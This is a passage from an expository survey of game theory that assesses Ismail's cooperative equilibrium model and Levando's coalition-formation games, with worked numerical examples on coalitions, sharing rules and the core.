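The proof is by induction. A parallel game has fewer players than the original, and each move leaves fewer decisions to make, so the solution of any game depends only on smaller games. Coalition-proof equilibrium and equilibrium binding agreements also use recursion, but they let a deviating group split only into smaller groups. In Ismail's model, members of a deviating group can also join outsiders, because a merger still leads to a game with fewer players.

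The fixed order of moves largely determines which coalition forms. In the three-player cycle, which has no stable partition, player 1 prefers player 2 as a partner, player 2 prefers player 3, and player 3 prefers player 1. Suppose the players act in the order 1, 2, 3 and decide only whom to join. If player 1 stays alone, players 2 and 3 form a pair. Player 3 would leave that pair for player 1, and player 2, who would then be alone, would also accept player 1. Player 1 prefers player 2, so the procedure stops at {1,2}. Players 2 and 3 would both rather be together, but the procedure considers only coalitions that include player 1, because player 1 is the one choosing. If player 2 moved first, the pair would be {2,3}.

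Computation grows exponentially with the number of players. If every coalition is feasible and all the other players move later, the first player has seven possible mergers to consider in a four-player game and 524,287 in a 20-player game. Each merger leads to a parallel game with further parallel games of its own. Even checking a proposed solution is laborious, because the solution includes a plan for every parallel game.

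### What the coalition utilities decide

The procedure takes as given what each coalition wants and how its members share the proceeds. Changing either can change the prediction.

In a three-player example, Ismail assumes that a coalition tries to maximize the payoff of its worst-off member. Player 1 chooses left or right, player 2 chooses between two moves, and then player 3 chooses the final payoffs from the two remaining options.

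| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3's options |
|---|---|---|
| Left | a | (5, 5, 3) or (2, 2, 1) |
| Left | b | (4, 4, 5) or (1, 6, 4) |
| Right | c | (3, 1, 2) or (2, 2, 6) |
| Right | d | (1, 1, 6) or (6, 3, 5) |

If player 1 stays alone, player 1 does best by going right, which leads to (2, 2, 6). Going left would lead players 2 and 3 to merge and choose (1, 6, 4). Players 1 and 2 can both improve on (2, 2, 6) by merging to reach (5, 5, 3). This threat makes player 3 willing to merge with player 1 and accept (6, 3, 5), although player 3 prefers (2, 2, 6).

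Ismail then replaces (3, 1, 2) with (3, 4, 3). If players 1 and 3 have merged and player 2 chooses c, they will now pick (3, 4, 3), because the smaller of their two payoffs is 3 there and only 2 in (2, 2, 6). Player 2 therefore switches from d, which gives 3, to c, which gives 4. Players 1 and 3 can't reach (6, 3, 5), and the final outcome is (5, 5, 3). But if coalitions maximised their total payoff, players 1 and 3 would answer c with (2, 2, 6), which gives them 8 instead of 6. Player 2 would again choose d, and the outcome would still be (6, 3, 5).

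The sharing rule is just as important in Ismail's application to oligopoly. In a variant of the earlier three-firm market, where each unit earns 12 minus total output, firm 1 chooses its output first, and firms 2 and 3 observe it and respond. Ismail assumes that each member of a coalition receives what it would earn if all the firms were separate, plus an equal share of the gain from merging.

| Arrangement | Leader | Each follower | Total |
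|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| The followers merge | 18 | 4.5 | 27 |
| Full cartel, with Ismail's sharing rule | 17.3 | 9.3 | 36 |

The leader knows that the followers will merge anyway, so it prefers 18 outside a cartel to 17.3 inside one. Together, the firms earn 9 less than they would in a full cartel. This loss comes from the sharing rule, which measures the gain from the payoffs when all three are separate, (12, 4, 4), even though the followers would not stay separate. If the firms instead started from (18, 4.5, 4.5) and shared the extra 9 equally, they would get 21, 7.5 and 7.5. All three would gain, and the same procedure would predict a full cartel.

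### Does the model contain both theories?

The non-cooperative part of Ismail's claim to unify the two theories is sound. If the only feasible coalitions are single players, there are no parallel games, and the procedure reduces to backward induction. Ismail proves that the equilibrium strategies are then exactly the subgame-perfect ones. In a game where all players move simultaneously and only once, these are the Nash equilibria.

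Ismail does not show that characteristic function games and their core are also special cases. A coalition's utility may come from a characteristic function, but we would still have to specify an order of moves and a division of each coalition's worth. The solution also cannot always equal the core, because a cooperative equilibrium system always exists and the core may be empty. For example, the core is empty in Maschler's game, where any pair earns 8 and all three players together earn 9. If coalitions share equally and the players again choose partners in the order 1, 2, 3, players 2 and 3 form a pair. Neither would gain by switching to player 1, so player 1 gets nothing.

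The outcome can fall outside the core even when the core is non-empty. In the earlier game where players 1 and 2 earn 10 as a pair and all three players earn 14, equal sharing makes the pair form in this model too. This wastes the other 4 units, so the outcome is not in the core. If we specify shares of 5.2, 5.2 and 3.6 for the grand coalition, it forms, and this division is in the core, but we had to choose the division ourselves. Ismail leaves open whether some general class of coalition utilities, perhaps derived from a characteristic function, would guarantee efficiency, and whether extending the model to network formation would produce the Shapley value.

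Chander and Wooders, in *The Subgame Perfect Core*, stay closer to cooperative theory. They refine the core of a game tree as subgame-perfect equilibrium refines Nash equilibrium, and show that each resulting payoff list is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome of a modified tree. In *Subgame Perfect Cooperation in an Extensive Game*, a coalition also becomes a single player in the tree, and its possible members at any point are the players who still have decisions to make. But players outside the coalition stay separate, as under the singletons rule, so in the market-entry game firms 2 and 3 could not regroup against firm 1. Ismail also notes that this core can be empty.

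### A family of games with larger and larger coalitions

*Formation of coalition structures as a non-cooperative game* (Levando, 2017) extends Nash's model without using a tree. The players move simultaneously, each choosing a partition of the players into coalitions of at most K members and an action to take in that partition. Since they may choose different partitions, a fixed rule known to all of them turns their choices into a single partition. Payoffs depend on that partition and on everyone's actions.

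If K = 1, every player is alone and the game is Nash's. Raising K adds partitions and strategies but keeps the old ones, so each game contains the one before it. If there are finitely many strategies, Nash's theorem guarantees that every game in the family has an equilibrium, though players may need to randomise.

In Levando's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses an action and whether to be alone or together, and a pair forms only if both choose together. Four of the 16 combinations of choices are equilibria without randomisation. Both players take the selfish action in all four, including the one in which they form a pair. Unlike in Ismail's model, joining a coalition does not commit players to a joint plan. In a 2021 version of the paper, Levando therefore distinguishes being in the same coalition from helping one another as separate meanings of cooperation.

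Larger coalitions help if the modeller gives them better opportunities. In another of Levando's examples, two hunters can each catch a hare worth 8 on their own. A stag is worth 100 to each, but they catch one only if both choose to hunt together and to hunt a stag. With K = 1, they hunt hares. With K = 2, hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, and Levando presents it as the solution. But hunting hares alone is still an equilibrium, because neither hunter can form the pair by changing only their own strategy. Hart and Kurz's game, in which players name coalitions, has the same problem, so they tested for deviations by groups. Levando's definition mentions groups of up to K deviators, but its inequality is Nash's, which changes only one player's strategy at a time.

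The model can represent externalities between coalitions. For example, four colleagues choose whom to have lunch with. If one pair forms and the other two eat alone, the pair get 10 each and the other two get 3 each. If there are two pairs, or if everyone eats alone, each gets 3. Larger tables give everyone 0. In the equilibrium that Levando describes, each colleague picks one of the other three at random, and two people eat together if they pick each other. Exactly one pair then forms with probability 16/27, two pairs with probability 1/27, and all four eat alone with probability 10/27. If two colleagues agreed to pick each other while the others still chose at random, their expected payoff would rise from about 5.1 to about 9.2 each, but the equilibrium condition does not require stability against such agreements.

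Levando's family of games therefore includes Nash's game as an exact special case, but it doesn't include cooperative game theory. Every game in the family is an ordinary strategic game with a larger set of strategies. Raising K to the number of players allows the grand coalition to form, but doesn't add a binding agreement on what the coalition does or how it divides its worth. Levando contrasts the resulting equilibria with the core and the Shapley value, but doesn't derive either from the model.
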